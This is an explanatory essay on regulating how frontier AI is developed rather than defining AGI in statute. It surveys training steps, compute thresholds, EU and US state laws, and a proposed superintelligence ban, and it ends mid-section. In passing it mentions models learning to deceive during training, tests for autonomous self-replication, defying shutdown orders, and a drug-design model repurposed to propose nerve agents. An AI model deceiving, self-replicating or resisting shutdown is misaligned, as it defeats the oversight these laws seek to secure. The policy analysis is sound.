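# Regulating how AI is developed instead of defining artificial general intelligence

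## What it means to regulate how AI is made

Process-based AI laws regulate how developers gather data for AI systems, then train, test and release them. Such a law might require a developer to keep records of its training data, or to test a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. These duties apply whatever the finished system is called. Some members of the US Congress instead favour banning a particular kind of AI, which requires the law to define that kind.

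Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that roughly matches people across most mental tasks. A single such system could draft a contract or plan a chemistry experiment about as well as a professional. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds people across most of those tasks. Neither term has an agreed legal definition, and people draw the line between them in different places. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, applies "superintelligence" to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Under that wording, AI that only matched people would count as superintelligence, though most people would call it AGI.

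### From data to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten American firms build them, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Suppose one of these firms sets out to make a new language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot.

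Developing a model starts with data. The firm's software downloads billions of web pages, and staff add books, computer code, licensed archives and text generated by earlier models, known as synthetic data. Much of this is junk, so filters remove duplicates and spam. A cautious developer may also remove material it does not want the model to reproduce, such as laboratory detail on dangerous viruses. What remains can run to trillions of tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. An orderly developer will have an inventory of sources with their licences, the code of the filters, and a count of what each filter removed.

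The next step, training, has two parts. The model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the first part, the training software feeds in a stretch of text, has the model predict the next token, compares the prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to make the right token more probable. It repeats this across the whole body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage fluently, but it is not yet much use as an assistant.

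In post-training, which follows pre-training, engineers first train the model further on examples of good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring system grades each one, and the software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grades may come from people's preferences between two answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that when lawmakers first proposed thresholds based on computing power, the standard view was that pre-training took roughly 99 percent of the computation. OpenAI's September 2024 model, o1, relied on heavy reinforcement learning to produce long chains of reasoning before each answer, and by mid-2025 industry observers put the post-training share at 10 to 20 percent.

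The records from training are each run's settings, the logs of which chips ran for how long, the scoring rules, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that engineers save during training. The logs are seldom tidy, because runs often fail partway and restart from an earlier checkpoint, and some experiments produce nothing useful.

The firm then tests the model. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. Testers may give it a mock computer network to break into, or ask it for help with the hard parts of making a biological weapon. Other tests check whether the model's safeguards hold when a user writes prompts meant to get around them. Engineers also run evaluations during training, on saved versions of the model called checkpoints. A useful record includes the questions, the model's outputs, the scores, the exact version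 of the model and the conditions of the test. The same model often does better when it has more computing time to work on an answer, so a low score is weak evidence of safety if the conditions weren't recorded.

The last stage is release. The firm can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the model, or it can publish the weights, which it cannot then take back. Its own staff may already have used the model for weeks or months. This is called internal deployment, and it means that a model can do real work, and some harm, before any public launch. Release produces a record of who approved it and on what evidence, a public document about the model (usually called a model card or system card), and later a file of complaints and accidents.

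Engineers keep many of these records because they cannot repair a failed training run without the logs. But nobody inside the company needs a summary of the training data written for outsiders, and a developer may have commercial reasons not to write one.

### Training compute

Legislation gives special attention to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that computers carry out to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The similar abbreviation FLOPS often means floating-point operations per second, which is a speed rather than a total, and writers on AI policy sometimes confuse the two.

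The threshold in several bills is 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations every second would need about 3,200 years to get there. Ten thousand such chips in parallel, with no time lost, would need about 116 days. Developers can also estimate the figure from the design of the model, before any chip has run. A common rule of thumb for standard language models is

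training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens),

so that a model with one trillion parameters and sixteen trillion tokens of text comes to roughly 10²⁶.

Compute appeals to lawmakers because the figure is available early. Developers have to budget for computation in advance, whereas nobody can say with confidence what a model will be able to do until someone has built and tested it. But compute measures what went into a model and only indirectly what the model can do, and people disagree about how well it indicates danger.

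### Five things a law can aim at

Lawmakers who worry about such a model can choose what to regulate, and the most direct choice is the kind of system. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that meets its definition of superintelligence. Individuals who violated it could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty."

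A law can instead regulate how AI is used. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, prohibits AI systems that unfairly score people in ways that threaten their rights, however intelligent the system is. But regulating use alone is difficult because knowledge and control are split among different parties. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a chain that runs from the developer who trains a model, through the deployer who adapts it, to the user. Developers know their model's limitations but not how people will use it, while users may not know about faults that arose earlier in the chain. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some of the dangers that most concern them, such as a tendency to deceive, may arise during training. Users generally cannot detect these dangers, let alone correct them.

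A third possible target is harm, the most familiar of the three from ordinary liability law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sought damages if a developer broke that duty and such a harm followed.

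The law can also target the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer, as an illustration, a rule for any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They think frontier AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because developers keep changing their models and the systems around them. American regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself because a failure in its own procedures can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight.

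The AI Now Institute's *Regulate AI Throughout the Entire Life Cycle of Development* recommends that American states regulate AI from data collection and training through fine-tuning and deployment, with independent oversight and testing throughout. A narrower rule already exists in the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains.

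### Trigger and duty

Actual legislation mixes these five targets. SB 1047 used training compute and, after an amendment, cost to determine which models it covered. It also required developers to have safety plans and made them answerable for harm. The bill doesn't fit just one target because it had to decide both which models to cover and what to require of their developers.

A law on AI development needs a trigger, which is the test for which developers it covers, and a duty, which is what those developers must do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, separates the two more clearly than most. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, the July 2026 version has three tiers. Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. It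 must publish a report on each new frontier model when it deploys the model, and report serious safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates also have revenues above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months, it must also publish a safety framework (a written plan for which risks it tests for and what it does when a test shows danger), register with the government, and have an independent audit every year. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also hire a government-licensed outside body to continuously assess whether its precautions are adequate.

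The word "process" can mislead here because it can describe both how the bill determines who is covered and what it requires of them. The 10²⁶ test concerns how a model was made, while the framework, audit and reports are duties concerning how the company works. A law could use process in only one of these senses. For example, a statute could forbid all training runs above a certain size. It would apply because of a fact about training, but it would impose a plain prohibition, without requiring records or tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal instead covers companies based on their spending, then regulates their procedures and activities. The term "process-based law" is clearest when it refers to the duty.

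The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses its definition of superintelligence to determine both who falls under the ban and what they must not build, so an error in the definition affects both. The bill also has a process-based part. Its sponsors want a new federal agency to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of their life cycle, and they would pause advanced AI development until the agency has rules in place.

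A process-based duty still needs a trigger. If the trigger is based on spending, the law has to specify which spending counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text counts spending on research toward models whose reasoning is "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which is very close to a definition of AGI. The duty still depends on that definition, though less than a ban would, because the $1 billion threshold mostly determines who is covered.

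### The laws and bills

The EU AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, while models already on the market have until 2027, as Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported at the time. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and access to models, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In July 2026 the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main requirements for "high-risk" AI systems but not enforcement against providers of general-purpose models, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

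The three American state laws closely resemble one another. California's SB 53 came first, and the law firm Alston & Bird describes New York's RAISE Act as tracking it closely. A later amendment made the two even more similar, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois then went further than either by requiring independent safety audits, the first state requirement of its kind according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit requirement starts a year after the rest of the law. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September 2026, the magazine *Reason* reported that November.

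| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force, with enforcement under way | Duties for new models since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026; older models have until 2027 |
| California SB 53 | In force | Signed 29 September 2025; in effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, not yet in effect | Signed December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
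| Illinois SB 315 | Law, not yet in effect | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in Congress, not law | Introduced September 2026 |

No federal statute overrides the state laws. The main attempts to override them so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding similar duties, but its sponsors are rewriting it to let stronger state rules stand.

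## Why artificial general intelligence is hard to define in a statute

None of the four enacted laws, in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, makes a developer's duties depend on whether its model counts as AGI. A ban on AGI or superintelligence would need to define the term. Engineers would have to apply that definition before they start a training run, and a court might have to apply it years later in a case that could send someone to prison.

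### What a legal definition has to do

In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett proposed requirements for legal definitions. A definition should not be over-inclusive, covering things lawmakers have no reason to regulate, or under-inclusive, missing things they wanted to regulate. It should be precise enough to settle whether it covers a given case. People without technical training should be able to understand it, at least in principle, since many of the judges and company lawyers who use it will have none. It should be practicable, so that checking a case takes little effort. It should also be lasting, so its wording should not depend on features of the technology that will soon change.

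A speed limit of 70 miles per hour meets most of these criteria well. Drivers understand it, police can check it quickly with a radar gun, and it has stayed usable through many generations of cars. It does less well on scope, because driving at 80 is harmless on some empty roads and driving at 60 is reckless in fog. Most legal systems therefore have a separate offence of dangerous or reckless driving to cover cases the limit doesn't, and courts decide what qualifies.

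Whether a definition is too broad also depends on the law's purpose. A definition that covers every chatbot would be far too broad for a criminal ban, but perhaps sensible for a rule that chatbots must tell users they are machines.

Schuett applied these requirements to existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" and concluded that none met the most important ones. He advised lawmakers to drop the term and name the sources of risk instead, such as a training method, an application like facial recognition, or a particular capability.

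Lawmakers mostly haven't taken that advice. Paul Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), collected 100 definitions from regulations, legislation, national strategies and international agreements in 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. He broke them into recurring elements, such as autonomy, adaptiveness or prediction, and asked which real machines each would cover. A quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would treat a sundial or a dollar-store calculator as AI. Another third have no definition.

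A law covering any system that takes input from its surroundings and produces output on which people act would cover a sundial, which takes in sunlight and shows the time. The missing definitions are probably less serious than they sound, because the sample includes national strategies, which nobody can be prosecuted for breaking. Weitzel proposes a definition but thinks a single one is unlikely to work in every field. He also offers a framework for deciding when a law should err towards covering too much or too little.

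A definition of AGI also has to compare machines with people. The drafter has to specify which people, at which tasks, and to what extent the machine must outperform them. Researchers do not agree on what intelligence is, even in humans. Weitzel cites a 2007 collection in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered 71 definitions of intelligence and distilled them into one of their own.

### A score for general intelligence

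In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Gary Marcus and many others published *A Definition of AGI*. The paper aimed to standardize the term and measure how far current AI falls short of it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*. The group included people who disagree sharply about how close AGI is.

Their definition asks whether an AI matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To turn that into a number, they borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. It gave them ten domains, each worth ten points:

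- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

A system that scores 100 counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored about 57. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from experience as a new employee does.

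This definition is far more precise than any earlier one, and it lets a reader see where a model falls short. It would still cause problems as the trigger for a ban. If the statute set the line at 100, a system that surpassed every living scientist but processed sound poorly would be legal. If the line were 90, the law would treat a system with no long-term memory the same as one that could not process sound, although the difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about losing control of it. Equal weights are reasonable in a research paper, where they avoid arguments about which faculty matters most, but in a criminal statute they would create a loophole, because a developer could lower a model's score by up to ten points by shipping it without audio.

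The score also doesn't measure danger. The paper treats AI that could engineer a pandemic or run sophisticated cyberattacks as separate concepts from AGI. A specialised system might do either with a modest total score, so a law that aimed to prevent catastrophe but relied on this score would miss some dangerous systems, even if an agency administered the tests carefully.

### A contract that depended on the word

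OpenAI and Microsoft had to give "AGI" a legal meaning long before any legislature tried to. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Under their partnership, Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's technology except for AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. A great deal of money therefore depended on the definition, and OpenAI stood to gain from its own board's decision.

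The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. An accountant could apply such a test, or at least argue about it in familiar terms. But it has very little to do with intelligence, because profits also depend on whether OpenAI sells a system and how many people subscribe to it.

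In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their deal. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 whether or not that happened, so much less now depended on how AGI was defined. Over six years, two companies with excellent lawyers and full access to the models had added a dollar figure, then a panel, then a calendar date, but none of these made the concept of AGI any clearer.

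A legislature might copy the panel, but the panel would have a harder job in public law. OpenAI and Microsoft both agreed to be bound by it, and the losing side would lose money, whereas a criminal defendant would not have agreed to be bound.

Progress in AI has not settled what counts as AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Brockman did not say that it does qualify, though he has seen more of the model than any regulator is likely to. Senator Sanders announced his bill the same day.

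### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has a two-part definition of superintelligence. In the summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, one part covered systems that "match or exceed" human ability, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The other covered systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which could mean overthrowing the US government or merely undermining it.

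The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, apparently with different wording. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also describe AI that exceeds human ability, and neither mentions matching it. If the sponsors did delete the verb "match", they moved the permanent ban from AGI up to superintelligence. Companies trying to build AGI would care about that change more than anything else in the definition.

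Even the later wording leaves the answer to whoever draws up the list of domains. If the list has ten domains and a model beats people in four, including mathematics, the model is legal. If someone then splits mathematics into algebra, geometry, statistics and logic, and the model beats people in each, the same model leads in seven of thirteen domains. That is most of them, so its developer has committed a crime.

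The part about destroying or disempowering humanity avoids this problem because it doesn't count tasks, but it would be hard to prove that a system had that ability. Nobody can test for it directly, so a court would have to infer it from smaller tests and expert opinion, and experts disagree greatly about it. The answer would also depend on what the system was connected to. A model might be able to write a plan to do this but be unable to carry it out until somebody gave it a bank account and a laboratory.

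#### The precursor traits

The bill doesn't rely on catching superintelligence itself. It also bans systems with what it calls a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines, as Reason reports, as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- hack into computers
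- give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, meaning help beyond what the person could otherwise have found
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one trait, and the ban on deployment would include deployment inside the company. A system could therefore be illegal while far below human level at most tasks.

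"Could lead to" is a very weak condition because it sets no probability or time limit and does not specify what else would have to happen first. Even the ability to read could lead to superintelligence. The phrase would do little harm if a court treated the six traits as the complete list, since prosecutors would still have to prove one of them. But if the court treated the traits as examples, whether a defendant went to prison would depend on how it interpreted "could lead to".

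Several of the traits also don't fit the idea of a precursor well. Help with a chemical weapon is dangerous, but it is hard to see how it leads to superintelligence. Deception is an even broader trait, since it includes a poker program bluffing human players. The same chemistry that makes a model useful for medicine can also make it useful for weapons. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took a model that designed drugs and changed its scoring to reward toxicity. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. According to Roll Call, Casar says the bill would leave room for medical breakthroughs, but whether it would allow that drug-design model depends on how much help counts as uplift.

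#### Penalties and the mental state

Sanders and Casar compare the bill's maximum prison term of 20 years with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason points out that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so prosecutors would not have to show that anyone meant to build a forbidden system. American criminal law generally treats people as reckless when they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway.

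A law that bans AI systems with certain traits, and makes liability depend on recklessness, can make testing legally risky for developers unless it also requires them to test. An engineer who starts a training run after reading an internal test suggesting that the model will greatly speed up AI research could be reckless. An engineer at another firm who never commissioned such a test knows less, and so has a better defence.

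#### Models in use in late 2026

The trait concerning AI research shows how much the wording matters, because the leading models are already close to it or past it. If "automate" means carrying out the entire research and development process, from choosing a question to training a successor without staff, probably no model in use in late 2026 qualifies. If automating part of the process is enough, any good coding assistant qualifies, and so does the tuning software that researchers used to pick training settings long before chatbots existed.

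"Greatly accelerate" falls somewhere between those readings, and there is some evidence on it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI within research and development. Many people would call a doubling a great acceleration. But the estimate concerns what happened at a company, with its staff, its chips and several models working at once, while the bill concerns the capacity of a system. A prosecutor would need to show how much of the acceleration came from the model named in the indictment. The same model might accelerate research very little at a firm with few chips.

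Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, grants that "greatly" is open to debate but argues that "automate" is not. He also cites the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. By that description, the bill would outlaw what frontier labs are already building. A press release doesn't bind a court, and the sponsors may have been speaking loosely. On the ordinary meaning of the words, though, Schlangen is probably right that the "precursor" definition covers the best models of 2026, and a developer who read the statute honestly would have to stop building them.

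The bill's sponsors might not mind that it covers today's models. Sanders told reporters that it was "fairly insane" for the industry not to know where AI may go next, and that if its leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar argued that no other industry gets to set safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. Cappelletti also quotes support for the bill from some of the people who would have to obey it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's safety division, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself. If the aim is to stop frontier AI from advancing any further, the law is meant to cover today's models, so it isn't over-inclusive by Schuett's test.

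But the bill already has a simpler way to pursue that aim. Stan reports that its pause on advanced AI applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, and ends once the new department has its staff and clear rules. This threshold doesn't require a definition of intelligence. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. The ban on precursor traits, however, seems to have no end point. Read literally, it would still forbid a chartered company to build a coding assistant good enough to speed up AI research, even after the department had written its rules.

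Critics have mostly attacked the policy rather than the drafting. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called a ban on advances in AI a "profound mistake" in a statement (ITIF, 2026), citing medicine, productivity and costs for families. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was more sympathetic. He credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but said a "more measured approach" was necessary. Casar has since talked about a shorter bill aimed only at AI that improves AI. When an interviewer asked how that would work, he referred to the current bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

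Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill has the same target. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament. It aims to prevent the development of "artificial superintelligence systems" in the UK and beyond, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law because Parliament gives it little time. The American bill is also unlikely to pass, but it comes from a senator with a national following and would create a cabinet department to run the ban. No court in either country has yet had to interpret the word "superintelligence".

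### Banning the precursors precisely

A year before S. 5493, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez argued in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) that bans of this kind should target precursors, and do so with much greater care. She was responding to campaigners who define AGI as whatever AI could lead to human extinction. She argues that a rule that defines what it forbids by its outcome can't apply until that outcome has happened, and by then nobody would be left to enforce it.

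Taken literally, her argument is a little unfair to the campaigners, because a law can forbid creating a risk of extinction, just as reckless driving is a crime even when nobody is hurt. Her argument works better as a point about evidence. A jury can judge a reckless driver because people have seen thousands of crashes and know what leads to them. Nobody has seen an AI cause an extinction, so both sides can go on disputing whether a given system carries the risk.

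Hernandez's model is arms control. Nuclear agreements, she writes, never banned "whatever weapons might end humanity." They set thresholds that inspectors can check:

| What the threshold concerns | Threshold she cites |
|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Zero yield |
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg |
| Delivery systems | 500 kg payload over 300 km |

The legal history is more complicated than this. The figures for plutonium and uranium are the International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantities", roughly the amounts from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. Inspectors use these figures to plan their work, and they are not limits on what a state may own. The missile figures come from a voluntary export arrangement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, and it prohibits nuclear explosions without defining "explosion",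 so even zero yield is an interpretation of a vague word. Her practical point still holds, because an inspector with a scale can check whether a room contains eight kilograms of plutonium.

For AI, she suggests thresholds for capabilities, with illustrative examples such as autonomous replication (a model copying itself to new computers without help), acquiring resources at scale, and systematic deception. She would make developers who crossed a threshold strictly liable, without any proof of intent or carelessness. She worries about the precedent set by the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices. The list applies when a company markets or uses a system, but not when it builds one internally, and the usual penalty is a fine, which a rich company can treat as a cost of doing business. She compares the likely result to tax avoidance, where multinationals obey the letter of the law but escape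 perhaps 80 percent of its purpose, and an AGI ban that was "80% avoided" would be useless.

A law that forbids a clearly specified result and lets the developer work out how to avoid it is a serious alternative to process-based law. S. 5493 took this form but did not specify the result precisely. A precise version might prohibit anyone from keeping a model that, in a specified test environment, copies itself to a new server without assistance in five trials out of ten.

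Hernandez warns that if experts leave the definition to policymakers, companies will design around whatever crude measure the policymakers choose, most likely compute. But companies can design around a precise measure too, a problem Hernandez only partly addresses. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 listed some rifles by name and identified others by features such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed enough of these features to keep selling very similar guns. Under the replication rule, a developer would aim for four trials out of ten, just below the threshold of five. Strict liability would prevent the developer from arguing that it hadn't intended to reach five, but it wouldn't apply to a model that really does score four.

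A developer may also break a ban on possessing a dangerous capability before anybody knows that the ban applies. A government that produces plutonium knows what it is making, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. To act as early as Hernandez wants, the law would have to require developers to test saved versions of the model during training and to stop when a result came close to the prohibited level. Those requirements would regulate how the model is developed. Her precursor thresholds would determine when the developer must stop, and would be far more useful for that than in a prohibition alone.

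### Fuzzy words in criminal law

Perhaps a legal definition of AGI doesn't need to be so precise. In the post that prompted Hernandez's, a writer who uses the name TsviBT asked whether fuzzy definitions of AGI are a problem "when the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time." Courts send people to prison for reckless driving and negligent homicide, although neither crime is defined by a number. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that federal antitrust law was too vague to carry criminal penalties, even though defendants had to guess how much restraint of trade a jury would find undue.

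Hernandez answers that society can absorb a mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but could not absorb a mistake about AGI. She adds that fear of prison keeps people away from the line in ordinary criminal law, whereas she expects an AGI ban to rely on fines. S. 5493 makes her second answer less persuasive, because its penalties would keep most executives well away from the line. People who think crossing the line would be catastrophic would see that as an advantage of vague wording, but companies would also abandon harmless work that merely looked as if it might be covered.

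A legislature could also leave the hard cases to a body of experts. The department and advisory board in S. 5493 could publish tests, rule on particular models in advance, and revise the tests as models changed, which a statute cannot do itself. This is a good answer to the practical difficulties, but in the United States it depends on careful drafting. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous, so Congress would have to say plainly that the department may decide what counts as superintelligence. Congress would also need to give the department some principle to follow, so the drafters would still need a definition, though it could be looser.

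Under the constitutional guarantee of due process, a criminal law may be void for vagueness. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a statute is invalid if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning and would differ about how it applies. People deserve fair warning of what counts as a crime, and a law without clear standards lets police and prosecutors choose their targets.

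*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the most difficult precedent for S. 5493. A federal statute lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for violent felonies, which it defined to include any crime that "involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another." Judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and then estimate how risky that version was. The Court struck the clause down. Deciding whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence would involve similar guesswork about a chain of future inventions. But the Court said it was not casting doubt on laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did, and a prosecution over an existing model with actual test results would be closer to that.

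Other decisions would help the government. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court said that it tolerates more vagueness in laws with civil penalties and in economic regulation, because businesses can be expected to study the law and may be able to ask an agency what it means. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it held that someone whose conduct a law clearly covers can't challenge the law for being vague about other people's conduct. A company that announced it had built a superintelligence would therefore be unlikely to win by arguing that the law was vague.

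The recklessness requirement helps the government somewhat, because a defendant who knew the risk had some warning, but it doesn't fully remove the vagueness. An engineer can know exactly how much a model speeds up research and still not know whether a jury will decide that it does so "greatly".

The doctrine probably wouldn't invalidate the whole bill. A court would most likely reject the open-ended reading of "could lead to", and it might well save the rest by confining the ban to the listed traits. The prison terms are more vulnerable to challenge than the department's civil powers. Congress could make them much easier to defend by reserving them for clearly defined acts that an engineer would know she was committing, even if nobody could tell her whether the model was AGI. Such acts include training an advanced model without a charter, falsifying a test result, and defying an order to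 shut a system down.

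## The argument for regulating steps, and its record in other industries

Process-based law lets legislators require care in building powerful AI without first settling what counts as AGI. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of the harm that advanced AI could do is so large, or so hard to undo, that the law has to act before it happens.
2. Nobody can specify the dangerous property precisely enough, or measure it reliably enough in advance, for the law to forbid that property directly.
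3. Outsiders can observe the steps of development, which leave records and have an identifiable company behind them.
4. That company knows more about the risks of its own system than a regulator does.
5. Therefore the law should put duties on the steps, and make the company find and control the risks.

The conclusion follows only if careful development makes the resulting model safer, since a company could carry out every step with care and still produce a dangerous one. This assumption is easy to leave out because it sounds obvious, but it needs evidence more than any other part of the argument, and nearly all the long-run evidence comes from factories and slaughterhouses.

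### Testing the premises

The law usually deals with harm after it happens. If a badly made ladder breaks, the person who fell can sue, and that threat gives manufacturers a reason to make better ladders. This works when the damage is limited, someone can trace the cause, and the manufacturer can afford to pay. It would work badly for a model that helped somebody start an epidemic. But courts can put right many of the harms AI causes, such as losses from a chatbot's wrong tax advice. The case for acting before harm occurs is therefore strong for the most capable models and fairly weak for most others. It also supports a ban just as well as it supports duties on development.

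The difficulty of measuring danger is a problem for process-based laws too, because they also rely on tests. But a test that is too unreliable to define a crime can still be worth requiring, because its result can justify caution without justifying punishment. Burnt toast can set off a smoke detector, so an alarm doesn't prove arson, but it is a good reason to check the kitchen. The difficulty also doesn't apply to every ability. Testers can measure some fairly well, such as breaking into a mock computer network, and a legislature could set limits on those directly.

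AI development leaves records, and a training run that occupies ten thousand chips for months is hard to hide. Software produces most of a training log, but the company chooses what goes into a risk assessment, which makes it less reliable as evidence. Once a company publishes a model's weights, there is also no longer a single identifiable developer, because anybody with suitable chips can train the model further.

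Developers almost certainly know more than regulators about their own models, but they may still know very little, since they often discover an ability only by testing for it. Knowing about a risk also doesn't give a company any particular reason to tell the government. Much of the theory behind process-based law concerns this last problem.

### Management-based regulation

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide what a firm does into planning, acting and producing outputs, and say a regulator can step in at any of these stages. Suppose a factory's workers breathe in solvent. The government could set a fixed technical rule, such as requiring a particular ventilation hood. It could set an outcome target, such as a limit on the solvent in the air, and let the factory decide how to meet it. Or it could use management-based regulation, which would require the factory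 to study where its workers might breathe solvent, write a plan to prevent it, train staff in the plan, check whether the plan works and correct it when it doesn't.

The right one for a problem depends mainly on how cheaply the government can measure the harm and how similar and stable the regulated firms are.

| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ, or their technology changes quickly |
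|---|---|---|
| Government can measure the harm cheaply | Fixed technical rules or outcome targets | Outcome targets |
| Government can't measure the harm cheaply | Fixed technical rules | Management-based regulation |

Frontier AI fits the bottom right-hand corner, but only because it changes so quickly. The handful of companies that build frontier models use broadly similar methods, so at any one moment they are more alike than meat plants are. But a 2023 technical rule on how to conduct pre-training would have missed much of what mattered two years later, when developers were putting far more of their computation into reinforcement learning.

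Coglianese and Lazer recommend the approach mostly for cases where the other two aren't feasible, but warn that the conditions that stop a government from writing good technical rules may also stop it from recognising good management. An inspector who can't tell what makes a model dangerous may not be able to tell a serious safety plan from one that only sounds plausible.

#### Why a firm might prefer not to look

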